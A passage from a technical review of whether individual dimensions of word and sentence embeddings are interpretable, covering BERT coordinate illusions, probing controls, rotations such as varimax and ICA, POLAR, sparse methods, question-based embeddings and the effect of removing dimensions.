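Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow range of language. A simple linear classifier could distinguish most of the collections using only the embeddings, so they occupy different regions of the space. The Quora questions that score highest on a direction can therefore be far from the highest-scoring sentences in novels and have nothing in common with them.

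The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences near one another, so sentences on the same topic tend to have similar scores on any direction. Suppose a collection has 1,000 topics with 200 sentences each. Suppose also that, along a random direction, the topic averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences within each topic vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest topic average will typically be about 3.2 and the next about 2.9. About ten sentences from the highest topic will score above 3.7, compared with one from the next. So about nine of the top ten sentences will share a topic, even though the direction has no meaning. Which topic they share depends on the topics in the collection.

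To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a set's top sentences were to one another, relative to their similarity to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. This measure was 2.6 times as high for sets with a pattern as for sets without one. The result supports local similarity as a cause, but doesn't establish their conclusion that it is the main one.

Unusual sentences add to the effect. The 1 percent of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. But leaving out the most unusual 10 percent of questions did not remove the illusion.

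The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The most cautious annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous found 1.6. Imagined patterns can't explain the whole result, because the same annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

### Some patterns do hold across collections

BERT's coordinates still carry information that holds across collections. For each coordinate, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by their value on it, then checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, 23 to 30 percent of the coordinate-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance.

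About 1.6 percent of pairs had the same trend in all four collections, whereas only about 0.06 percent would if the trends in the collections were unrelated. The 1.7 percent chance rate applies only to a single collection. The tokens with the most consistent trends included quotation marks, "can", "is" and "are", which a reader looking for a topic could easily overlook.

Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't repeat this analysis with random directions. A random direction would also capture some information about common tokens, so the result shows that meaningful directions exist but not that the coordinate axes are special.

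A coordinate therefore needs to do better than random directions as well as random sentences. Beating random sentences only shows that the embedding places similar texts together, as any useful embedding does. De Varda and colleagues ran the stronger kind of test by comparing the original axes with rotated ones, and they found only a small advantage for the original axes.

### Searching beyond real words

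Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, looked for the input that most increases a given coordinate of BERT's internal vectors, whether or not that input corresponds to a word. They started from a random input and adjusted it step by step to raise the coordinate. Across 924 coordinates in 12 layers, the optimised inputs reached an average value of 42.5, while the best real word for each coordinate averaged 1.3, or 3 percent of that.

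Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single coordinates don't encode words. The low percentage is weak evidence for this, because the optimised inputs were unlike anything BERT receives in practice. Their average cosine similarity with the nearest word was 0.12, and the researchers acknowledge that the inputs may be artificial and score highly because of quirks in the network. A coordinate could order real words sensibly and still have a far higher value for such an input.

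Optimising a group of 250 coordinates together produced a result closest to the intended word in 67 percent of cases. Some success was likely, because the groups were chosen for how strongly the intended word activated them. Groups of ten coordinates chosen in the same way almost never recovered the word, which fits the view that information about a word is spread over many coordinates.

### Predicting properties that people have named

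Another approach starts with known properties instead of a list of top-scoring words or sentences. Researchers train a predictor on the embeddings of some words and test whether it correctly predicts the properties of other words. They often treat success as evidence that the embeddings encode those properties.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. They rely on experiments described in more detail by Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) in *Prediction is not Explanation*. The predictors used BERT's static embeddings and three sets of properties. The McRae and Buchanan sets list properties that people named for each word, such as being a bird for "raven". The Binder set has people's ratings of how strongly words relate to 62 properties, such as brightness or taste.

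For the first two sets, the score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the ten predicted properties were correct with how many of the correct ones were among them. For the ratings, it is a rank correlation. In the shuffled version, each word got random properties but kept the same number of them:

| Property set | Real properties | Shuffled properties | Real properties predicted from themselves |
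|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, 541 nouns | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan, 4,436 words | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Binder, 534 words | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' results, the shuffled properties scored only 33 to 41 percent as high as the real ones, although they write that the two reached "nearly the same scores". Shuffled scores so far above zero are still surprising, because an embedding can't contain information about properties assigned at random.

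The F1 of 0.10 after shuffling is probably due to some properties being more common than others. In the McRae set, the average word has 13.4 of the 2,526 properties. If shuffling had made every property equally likely, ten guesses would include about 0.05 correct ones on average, and F1 would be about 0.005. The higher score suggests that common properties stayed common after the shuffle. A predictor could then get much of its score by guessing the most common properties for every word, without using the embedding.

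The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose people rate nearly everything high on visibility and low on smell. A predictor that always ranks visibility above smell will usually be right, even though it gives the same ranking for a rose as for a brick.

Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating in the Binder set with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property. The predictor scored 0.71, almost as high as with the real ratings. A fixed ranking of the properties may also explain this score, because the property names are the same for every word and the longest ones will have the largest differences for most words.

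In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues gave the nouns false categories, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But categories are only some of each word's properties, and the others stayed correct, so the score could not have fallen very far. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the predictor is insensitive to meaning.

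### Controls for prediction

These results make a high prediction score weaker evidence that embeddings encode the properties, but they don't show that the properties are absent. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.25 and 0.10 to overall similarity between words. If "raven" lies close to other birds, a predictor can predict that ravens have feathers even if nothing in the embedding represents feathers separately.

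To measure similarity directly, they found each word's ten nearest neighbours twice, once using the predicted properties and once using the real ones. In the Binder set, 56 percent of the neighbours matched, compared with 19 percent for shuffled properties and 30 percent for the differences in length. This measure separates real properties from nonsense much better than the rank correlation did.

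Other controls can test individual properties. Researchers could shuffle complete lists of properties among words, which keeps each property equally common, and report only the improvement over that baseline. They could also score each property separately across words, so that giving every word the same answer earns no credit. To rule out guessing from general similarity, they could test words within one category, for example by checking whether the predictor can tell birds that fly from birds that don't.

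An untrained model is a useful control too. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks trained on chess moves, in which predictors of castling rights scored 0.89 even on an untrained network. Castling rights are closely related to how many moves the players have made, so predictors could score well without using anything a network had learned about chess.

Even a prediction that passes all these controls is weak evidence about any single coordinate. The predictors combined all 768 coordinates, so they could succeed even if each property lay along a direction that mixes many of them. To support a claim about coordinate 80, a predictor would have to use that coordinate alone and do better than it does when random directions replace it.

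### Changing the coordinate

Researchers can't tell whether a model uses a coordinate from its predictors or the words or sentences that score highest on it. They have to change the coordinate's value and observe the model's output. This test also needs a random baseline.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions stayed at random values while the other parts were trained. In one test, they edited features to change the country that the language model Gemma-2-2B gives for Paris to Japan, while keeping French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. Ordinary features scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. An edit that did nothing would score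 about 0.5, so random directions gave roughly a third to a half of the improvement that ordinary features gave.

In a third version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version scored 0.73, as high as the ordinary features, but its directions were far from random. With Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, a direction within this limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept direction, while a random one typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues see the equal scores as a sign that the test can't identify learned features, but the fully random version is the better baseline, and ordinary features clearly beat it.

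### Tests for a proposed meaning

Before accepting that coordinate 80 represents concreteness, for example, we should check four things:

- **New texts:** The description should predict which items score high in collections that played no part in suggesting it. It should also predict differences between items in the middle of the range.
- **Random directions:** The coordinate should fit the description better than random directions do. If someone picked it as the best of 768 coordinates, the fair comparison is with the best of 768 random directions.
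- **Retrained models:** If the claim goes beyond one set of embeddings, the same property should line up with a single coordinate in newly trained versions, even if that coordinate has a different number.
- **Intervention:** If the claim is that a model uses the coordinate, changing its value should affect the output in the way the description predicts, and more than an equally large change along a random direction.

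## Can rotation or retraining produce readable dimensions?

If coordinates are hard to read because their axes point in nearly arbitrary directions, rotating the axes might help. Rotation leaves all cosines unchanged, so it doesn't affect results on cosine similarity tests. But it is hard to choose one of infinitely many rotations without knowing the meanings in advance. Other methods assign meanings to the axes first or train a new embedding under constraints that favour readable coordinates, and they usually lose some accuracy.

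### Rotations from factor analysis

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, applied psychologists' factor rotations, including varimax, to word vectors. They looked for axes on which each word has only a few large values and each coordinate has large values for only a few words. If λᵢⱼ is the value of word i on coordinate j, the rotation minimises

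f = (1 − κ) Σ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₗ² + κ Σ λᵢⱼ²λₖⱼ²

The first sum runs over all words and all pairs of different coordinates, so it grows when a word has several large values. The second runs over all coordinates and all pairs of different words, so it grows when many words have large values on the same coordinate. The number κ sets the balance between the two. Varimax, for example, sets κ to 1 divided by the number of words.

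In the earlier example with pleasantness and concreteness, the 45-degree rotation put the pleasant word at (0.71, 0.71) and the concrete word at (−0.71, 0.71), which makes each sum equal to 1. Rotating back puts the words at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both sums fall to 0. The formula finds the readable axes without any information about meaning, but only because each word has just one of the two properties.

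Park and colleagues trained 300-coordinate vectors for 306,491 words on Wikipedia. They scored each coordinate with an automatic version of the intruder test. The score is the average cosine distance between the intruder and the coordinate's top five words, divided by the average distance among those five. A score of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out.

| Axes | Word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
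| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Varimax, perpendicular | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax, perpendicular | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony, perpendicular | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Varimax, oblique | 1.398 | 1.222 |

Factor parsimony uses only the second sum (κ = 1) and barely helps. The other methods in the table set κ below 0.001. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from giving each word few large values.

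One of the original word2vec coordinates had as its top words "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". After the parsimax rotation, the top words of one coordinate were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and other coordinates grouped US states, paintings or terms from biology. Rotations that keep the axes perpendicular don't change the distances used in the score, so the comparison with the original axes is fair. The original axes are close to arbitrary, so they also serve as a rough baseline for random directions.

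Rotated coordinates rarely have a clear group of words at both ends. With parsimax, the scores at the two ends had a correlation of −0.73 across coordinates, so a coordinate with a clear group at one end usually had unrelated words at the other. These coordinates work more like tags, such as "about paintings", than like Osgood's scales between opposites.

Orthogonal rotations preserve cosines, so they left the scores for word similarity and analogies unchanged. Accuracy on four classification tasks changed by at most 1 percentage point. With oblique varimax, which does change cosines, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.422, but accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65.2 to 62.4 percent.

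### Why PCA misses these axes

When all directions have the same variance, PCA has no reason to prefer any of them, even if the data clearly have a shape.

Suppose pleasantness and concreteness are independent, and that each is 0 for eight words in nine and equally often 3 or −3 for the rest. Both then have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 9. Along an axis at angle θ to the pleasantness axis, the variance is still 1, but the kurtosis is

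9 − 3 sin² 2θ

which is 9 on the two original axes and only 6 halfway between them. A search for the highest kurtosis would therefore find pleasantness and concreteness, while PCA would find nothing to choose between.

This happens because a mixture of independent quantities tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves, which is the general rule behind the central limit theorem. If both properties were normally distributed, the kurtosis would be 3 at every angle, and no method could recover the original axes from the shape of the data.

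### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, searches for the axes along which the data look least normal. Its original purpose was to separate mixed signals, such as several people talking at once in a recording. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of each coordinate.
2. Whiten the vectors, usually with PCA, so that every direction has a variance of 1.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values along each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

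Rotating whitened vectors keeps their coordinates uncorrelated, so PCA and ICA both produce uncorrelated coordinates. They differ only in which axes they choose.

ICA is closely related to the factor rotations. On whitened data, minimising the first sum in Park and colleagues' formula is the same as maximising the total kurtosis, because rotation does not change the total of that sum and the sum of all λᵢⱼ⁴. Carrington and colleagues showed that we can apply any invertible matrix to a set of word vectors without changing how well the model fits the text. ICA's whitening step undoes any stretching that such a matrix causes, and its final rotation undoes the rest. In principle, then, ICA finds the same axes in every equally good version of the vectors, apart from their order and signs, whereas PCA and varimax can undo a rotation but not a stretch.

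In Musil and Mareček's intruder test, ICA raised people's score from 31 to 42 percent. The score can't approach 100 percent, because components usually have a theme at only one end. If every component had one perfectly clear end and people guessed at the other, they would score 60 percent. By the same reasoning, a score of 42 percent would mean about 55 percent of components have a clear end.

PCA did no better than the original coordinates. GPT-3.5 passed 46 percent of the questions for ICA, 28 percent for the original coordinates and 27 percent for principal components. Since the PCA and ICA components are equally uncorrelated, removing correlation can't explain why the ICA components are readable. Musil and Mareček suspect that PCA puts as much information as possible into the first few components and leaves mostly noise in the others.

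*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) found the same order using a distance ratio similar to the one Park and colleagues used. For 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, the ratio was 1.13 with PCA, 1.26 with varimax and 1.57 with ICA.

The themes are often narrow. Musil and Mareček found separate components for years, percentages and basketball scores, and one for the surnames of famous people called David. Components can also be combined. Multiplying each word's score on a sound component by its score on an animal component ranked "growl", "barking" and "purr" highest.

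ICA can also show why two words are similar. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) split the cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" in whitened GloVe vectors into one product per axis. The products added up to 0.485, and a single axis, for the spectrum, contributed 0.296 (0.535 × 0.554), or 61 percent. The next largest contribution was 0.030. "Light" also had a high value on an ICA axis for boxing, presumably because of weight classes. With PCA axes the total similarity was the same, but no axis stood out.

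### Do the same axes recur?

If ICA axes reflect something in language, they should appear again in other embeddings. In the 2023 study, Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese. They used translations to match each axis with the most correlated axis in another language. The best-matched axes had themes such as first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. The researchers found similar matches between fastText and BERT's contextualised vectors, and between word vectors and models that process images.

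They also used the matched axes to translate English words into five languages, counting a translation as correct if it was the nearest word. They compared this with two methods that learn a mapping from known translations, and repeated the test after scrambling each language's vectors with a random rotation and random scaling:

| Method | Correct, original vectors | Correct, scrambled vectors |
|---|---|---|
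| Learned linear map | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Learned rotation | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Scrambling hardly affected ICA, as expected from the argument about whitening. ICA also did far better than PCA, so many of its axes must correspond across languages. On the original vectors, however, the learned methods got more than four times as many words right as ICA. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe ICA as comparable to the learned methods, but this is true only of the learned rotation on scrambled vectors.

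Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, checked how stable the axes are across runs. ICA starts from random values, so two runs on the same vectors can give different axes. For each of three languages, they ran ICA ten times on fastText vectors and grouped the resulting 3,000 axes into 300 clusters. They counted a cluster as stable if its axes were much more similar to one another than to axes in other clusters, with a quality score above 0.8 out of 1. English had 118 stable clusters, Chinese 104 and Japanese 64.

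They then tested which of 118 axes from each language matched. All three languages shared 26 axes, with themes such as religion, fishing and mathematics, and another 21 axes matched between two languages. The test allowed few false positives, so it may have missed some real matches, and 54 of the Japanese axes were below the stability threshold. Even so, the "universal" axes are a minority, though the evidence for them is strong because each language's vectors were trained separately on different text.

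Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched axes were similar. They report an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.36 as support for the matches. But this score measures how much the judges agreed with one another, not how many matches they accepted.

Yamagiwa and colleagues (2024) compared GloVe with the contextualised vectors of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, and found more than 100 axes with common themes. Unlike Li and colleagues, they didn't use repeated runs, so some of these axes may be less stable than they look.

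### Uncorrelated but still dependent

Despite its name, ICA doesn't make the components of word vectors independent. It finds the most independent axes that a linear transformation can produce, and some dependence remains. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured it with

E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²)

which is the average, over all words, of the squared value on axis i times the squared value on axis j. Each axis has mean 0 and variance 1, so the result is 1 if the two are independent. Squaring removes the signs, so the measure shows whether two axes tend to have large values for the same words, even if their correlation is 0.

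Suppose each of two axes is 0 for 90 percent of words and √10 or −√10 for the other 10 percent, with the signs chosen at random. Each axis then has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0. If the axes are independent, both are nonzero for 1 percent of words, and the measure is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. If both are nonzero for 2 percent of words, the measure is 2, which in this example means the axes are active together twice as often as they would be if they were independent.

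Oyama and colleagues found a value of 1.927 between an axis with the top words "dishes", "sauce" and "fried" and another with "beer", "ale" and "brewing". The value was 0.990 between the food axis and an axis with "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher". It reached 2.323 between an axis for DNA and one for acids, largely because of words that belong to both topics, such as "ribose".

The dependence between axes seems to come from related meanings. If it came from some words having larger values on every axis, all pairs of axes would have values well above 1, but most axes that Oyama and colleagues list have at least one partner with a value very close to 1. To test this more widely, they gave GPT-4o mini the top words of 100 axes and asked whether each axis was more closely related to the axis most dependent on it or to a randomly chosen axis with low dependence. The model chose the most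 dependent axis 69 percent of the time and the low-dependence axis 27 percent of the time.

This kind of dependence is hard to avoid with readable axes. Food and drink are overlapping topics, so a food axis and a drink axis will often be active for the same words.

### Axes named in advance

ICA leaves people to work out what each axis means. POLAR, which Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The POLAR Framework*, starts with the names. It borrows Osgood's scales between opposites and works on existing vectors:

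1. Take a list of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold".
2. Subtract one word's vector from the other's to get a direction for each pair.
3. Write each word's vector as a weighted sum of these directions.
4. Use the weights as the word's new coordinates.

POLAR converts a word's original vector w into a new vector e that satisfies Dᵀe = w, where D is a matrix with one direction per row. Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 word pairs, each defining one direction, for vectors with 300 coordinates, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. The new coordinates are also highly redundant, since at most 300 of them can vary freely and at least 1,168 eigenvalues of their correlation matrix must therefore be 0.

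With so many pairs, many sets of weights give the same word vector, and POLAR chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. This makes the weights harder to interpret than they seem from their names, because each one depends on which other pairs are included. Suppose a word's vector equals the hot/cold direction, so its weight on that pair is 1. If we add a second pair with exactly the same direction, such as "heat" and "chill", POLAR gives each pair a weight of 0.5. The word's hot/cold weight has halved, although neither its vector nor the meaning of "hot" has changed. Kozlowski and colleagues' cosine scores don't have this problem, because each depends on only one direction.

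The weights become unreliable when the number of pairs is close to 300, so Mathew and colleagues leave that range out of their results. Random-matrix theory gives a reason. When there are as many random directions as coordinates, γ is 1 and the lower limit of the Marchenko-Pastur range, (1 − √γ)², is 0. Some directions in the space are barely covered, so reaching them takes very large weights.

Mathew and colleagues also tried to choose a smaller set of pairs that were closer to perpendicular. Their formula picks the pair with the lowest average dot product with those already chosen. But dot products can be negative, so the formula would pick a pair that points the opposite way to a chosen one over a pair at a right angle to it. Minimising the absolute value would fix this. In practice, the choice of pairs made little difference except in small sets, and 400 pairs were enough for most tasks.

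The effect on performance was mixed:

| Test | Word2vec | With POLAR | GloVe | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious news | 81.2% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Film reviews | 81.6% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| Noun phrases | 79.2% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| Analogies | 74.0% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Word similarity (WordSim-353) | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.733 |

Across nine word-similarity tests, POLAR lowered word2vec's score in eight but raised GloVe's in seven. Naming the dimensions can't have caused the gains. When there are more antonym pairs than original coordinates, the dot product of two POLAR vectors equals wᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹w′, where w and w′ are the original vectors and the rows of D are the antonym directions. This resembles whitening, with the antonym directions in place of the data. POLAR therefore shrinks directions along which opposites differ a lot, and GloVe seems to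 benefit from that.

To test readability, Mathew and colleagues showed three people 100 words, each with ten scales, and asked them to pick the five scales that best described each word. Five were the scales with the word's largest POLAR values, and the other five came from the bottom half. The scale people favoured was among POLAR's five for 88 percent of the words, compared with 50 percent by chance. All five of their top choices matched POLAR's for only 9 percent of the words, compared with 0.5 percent by chance.

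Even when a coordinate has a clear name, its values may not mean what the name suggests, and some of the top scales make little sense. For "phone", "mobile/stationary" came first, but the top five also included "solo/symphonic" and "dumb/philosophical".

### Sparse vectors and sparse autoencoders

A rotation can't produce more axes than the original embedding has coordinates. Sparse coding avoids this limit by learning a larger set of directions and writing each word vector as a weighted combination of a few of them. The weights form the new vector, so most of its entries are zero. Some versions require the entries to be non-negative, so a coordinate can only indicate how strongly a property is present.

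Park and colleagues compared their rotations with sparse vectors of 3,000 entries, made from the same word2vec vectors:

| Test | Original | Sparse | Sparse and non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning analogies | 66.8% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Grammatical analogies | 65.2% | 59.4% | 48.0% |
| Film reviews | 74.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Word similarity | 0.374 | 0.390 | 0.384 |

The sparse vectors do much worse on analogies, especially when their entries are non-negative, but slightly better at sorting film reviews. Analogies depend on adding and subtracting whole vectors, while a classifier can learn its own weights.

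The sparse vectors' distance ratios were 1.089 and 1.081, below the original vectors' 1.258, which would make the sparse vectors less readable. But sparse coding changes the cosines between words, so the scores aren't directly comparable if Park and colleagues measured distances within each set of vectors.

Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea with a neural network. *Position* (2025) describes the basic version, which turns an embedding x into a list of features z and then tries to rebuild x from z. In simple form, training minimises

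‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |zₖ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding and α sets the strength of the penalty on nonzero features. The list can be longer than the original embedding, because a single text usually involves only a few of the concepts found in the whole collection.

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of whole texts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) labels the features automatically, groups related ones into families and edits features to change search results. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses embeddings from SimLM, a search model, and tests how well search still works with the rebuilt embeddings. This test measures what is lost better than the size of the reconstruction error alone, because a small error can matter if it affects the details that separate one relevant document from another. Tests of the features' meanings also need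 the random-direction baseline that Korznikov and colleagues used for language models.

### Training coordinates to be coherent

Sparsity limits how many words a coordinate responds to, but those words could still be unrelated. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, added a training penalty that pushes each coordinate to respond to words that are close together. For one coordinate, the main part of the penalty is

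Σ vᵢ ‖rᵢ − m‖²

where rᵢ is the vector of word i, vᵢ is a weight proportional to the square of the word's value on the coordinate, and m is the weighted average of the word vectors. If only "March" and "April" have high values, the sum is small. If "granite" does too, it grows. A similar term applies to the coordinates that each word uses, and a further part of the penalty encourages every word to be near the centre of some coordinate it uses.

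The name "topological" comes from a proof that the coordinates form nearly the same overall shape as the words if the penalty is low enough and the averaging doesn't push points apart. For example, if the data lie on a circle, the coordinates should divide it into arcs.

Gaukstad and colleagues trained a small BERT model with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and 256 coordinates per word. They compared versions with and without the penalty, both with non-negative word vectors. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the top ten words of each coordinate belonged to one category. Over five runs, it accepted an average of 87.6 of the 256 coordinates with the penalty and none without it, so non-negative values alone weren't enough to make the coordinates readable.

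The result is weaker evidence of 81 separate meanings. Eleven of the accepted coordinates represent numbers, eight represent years, and another 26 represent groups of verbs with labels such as "past action verbs". Several of the number coordinates share top words, so they are probably correlated. The training penalty also rewards much the same property that the test measures, which is similarity among each coordinate's top words. Neither the penalty nor the test requires the coordinates to differ from one another.

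The penalty reduced accuracy slightly. The model with the penalty predicted 52.4 percent of hidden words correctly, compared with 53.3 percent for the non-negative model without it and 52.9 percent for an ordinary model. Each pass through the training data took about twice as long. It is not yet known whether the loss in accuracy would stay this small in a larger model, where 256 coordinates would have to cover far more than 2,000 words.

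### Coordinates that answer questions

The most direct way to make a coordinate readable is to define it by a question. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) represent a text by its answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They build on an earlier method called CQG-MBQA and add a hierarchy from general to specific questions:

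1. Use an ordinary embedding model to sort 6.8 million texts into clusters, then split those clusters into smaller ones.
2. Show a language model texts from inside and outside each cluster, and ask for ten questions that separate them.
3. Remove questions that don't separate the texts well or that nearly repeat others.
4. For each remaining question, train a small network to predict the answer from a text's ordinary embedding.

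The top level has 213 questions and the fourth has 13,914. More questions improve performance, but even the largest set falls short of ordinary embeddings:

| Embedding | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 questions | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Best ordinary model | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |

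The loss is modest for sentence similarity but severe for search. BM25, a standard formula for matching keywords, scores 43.2 on the same search tests, well above the score for the largest set of questions. A search often depends on a specific name or detail, which a question that covers thousands of texts can't capture.

Having so many questions also makes the embedding tiring to read, because explaining why two texts are similar means looking at every question answered yes for both. Oda and colleagues shorten the list by replacing specific questions with more general ones. For example, questions about a clinical context and about medical conditions both become a question about physical or anatomical concepts. This changes only the explanation, so it doesn't affect performance.

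The questions overlap by design. A text that mentions blood pressure thresholds is almost certainly about health, so the answers to a question about each will be correlated. Removing questions with similar wording reduces the overlap but can't remove correlations that come from the subject matter.

The answers can also be wrong, because a small network predicts them from an ordinary embedding. For the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", the model predicted yes for the question of whether the article was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. The question is clear, but the 1 in that coordinate means only that the network predicted yes.

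## How many dimensions of a sentence embedding can be removed?

Oda and colleagues' readable embeddings needed thousands of coordinates and still did poorly at search, but ordinary sentence embeddings can lose a large share of their coordinates and work almost as well. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six models on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. They deleted coordinates at random, using ten different random selections, and compared the scores with those of the full embeddings. Search scores are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

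| Model | Coordinates | Search score kept with a random half | Classification score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 97.8% |

Takeshita and colleagues summarise this as a loss of less than 10 percent, which is true of every entry except Contriever's search score. Cutting off the end of each vector instead of deleting random coordinates gave similar results. Five of the six models kept at least 80 percent of their performance until about 80 percent of the coordinates were removed, and E5-Mistral kept 90 percent of its search score with 90 percent removed.

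### Explanations that Takeshita and colleagues reject

Takeshita and colleagues found little support for the idea that embeddings still perform well after losing coordinates because the remaining ones contain much of the same information. They trained BERT and T5 to produce sentence embeddings and saved versions during training. As training went on, T5's coordinates became less correlated and its IsoScore rose. If overlap between coordinates were the explanation, later versions should have suffered more from losing half their coordinates, but they kept about the same share of their performance. Across versions, that share had a correlation of 0.45 with the average correlation between coordinates and −0.47 with IsoScore, both of which Takeshita and colleagues consider too weak to support the explanation.

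The test was not very sensitive, because the versions barely differed. Their average correlation stayed close to 0.09 and their IsoScore between about 0.07 and 0.08. An average correlation of 0.09 also implies a good deal of overlap, because it keeps the participation ratio of the standardised coordinates below about 123 (1/0.09²), however many coordinates there are. So the experiment can't rule out that overlap helps embeddings keep working when dimensions are removed.

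The evidence against outlier coordinates as the explanation is better. Five of the models had between one and five outliers, and removing them made no more difference than removing the same number of other coordinates. In E5-Mistral, removing the 32 outliers gave a search score of 0.651, compared with 0.626 after removing 32 others. These outliers seem to be harmful, but Takeshita and colleagues point out that the effect is too small to explain why half of all coordinates can be removed.

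### Do many coordinates do harm?

Takeshita and colleagues propose a different explanation. When they removed one coordinate at a time, the average score often went up. They call a coordinate "degrading" if removing it raises the score. E5-large had 430 degrading coordinates out of 1,024 on the classification tasks, and Contriever had 498 out of 768 on the search tasks. These were scattered evenly through the vectors, so random removal would delete helpful and harmful coordinates together, and the effects would partly cancel.

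However, each coordinate has a tiny effect. With any one coordinate removed, E5-large's average classification score stayed between about 0.714 and 0.715. Removing a coordinate that makes almost no difference will slightly raise or lower the score on a particular set of texts by chance, so a large share of coordinates will look harmful.

Harmful coordinates should also turn out to be harmful on more than one dataset. More than 20 percent of MPNet's coordinates lowered the score on five of the 13 search datasets, which Takeshita and colleagues take as a sign of shared harm. But suppose that every coordinate had a 40 percent chance of looking harmful on each dataset, independently of the others. The share that looked harmful on exactly five would be

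1,287 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁸ = 0.22

where 1,287 is the number of ways to choose five datasets out of 13. So chance alone could produce this result. No coordinate in any model looked harmful on all 13.

Removing only the degrading coordinates raised Sentence-T5's search score above that of the full embedding. Takeshita and colleagues seem to have identified these coordinates and tested their removal on the same datasets, which would make the result weaker evidence. Some of the coordinates may have lowered the score on those queries by chance, so the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

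### What a random half can still measure

Embeddings can survive the loss of half their coordinates even if none of them are harmful and none are duplicates. Search depends on the cosine between two vectors. For vectors u and v of length 1, this is the sum of D products, one for each coordinate. If we keep m coordinates at random, we can estimate the full sum by scaling up the part we have:

estimate = (D/m) Σ uᵢvᵢ

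where the sum runs over the kept coordinates. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is

D² (1 − m/D) s² / m

where s² is the variance of the products uᵢvᵢ across all D coordinates. If a vector of length 1 spreads its values evenly, each squared entry is about 1/D. If the entries of the two vectors are also unrelated, their products have a variance of about 1/D × 1/D = 1/D². Putting this into the formula cancels the D² and leaves a typical error of

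√((1 − m/D)/m)

For 512 of 1,024 coordinates, this is √(0.5/512) = 1/32, or about 0.03.

| Coordinates kept out of 1,024 | Typical error in the cosine |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.05 |
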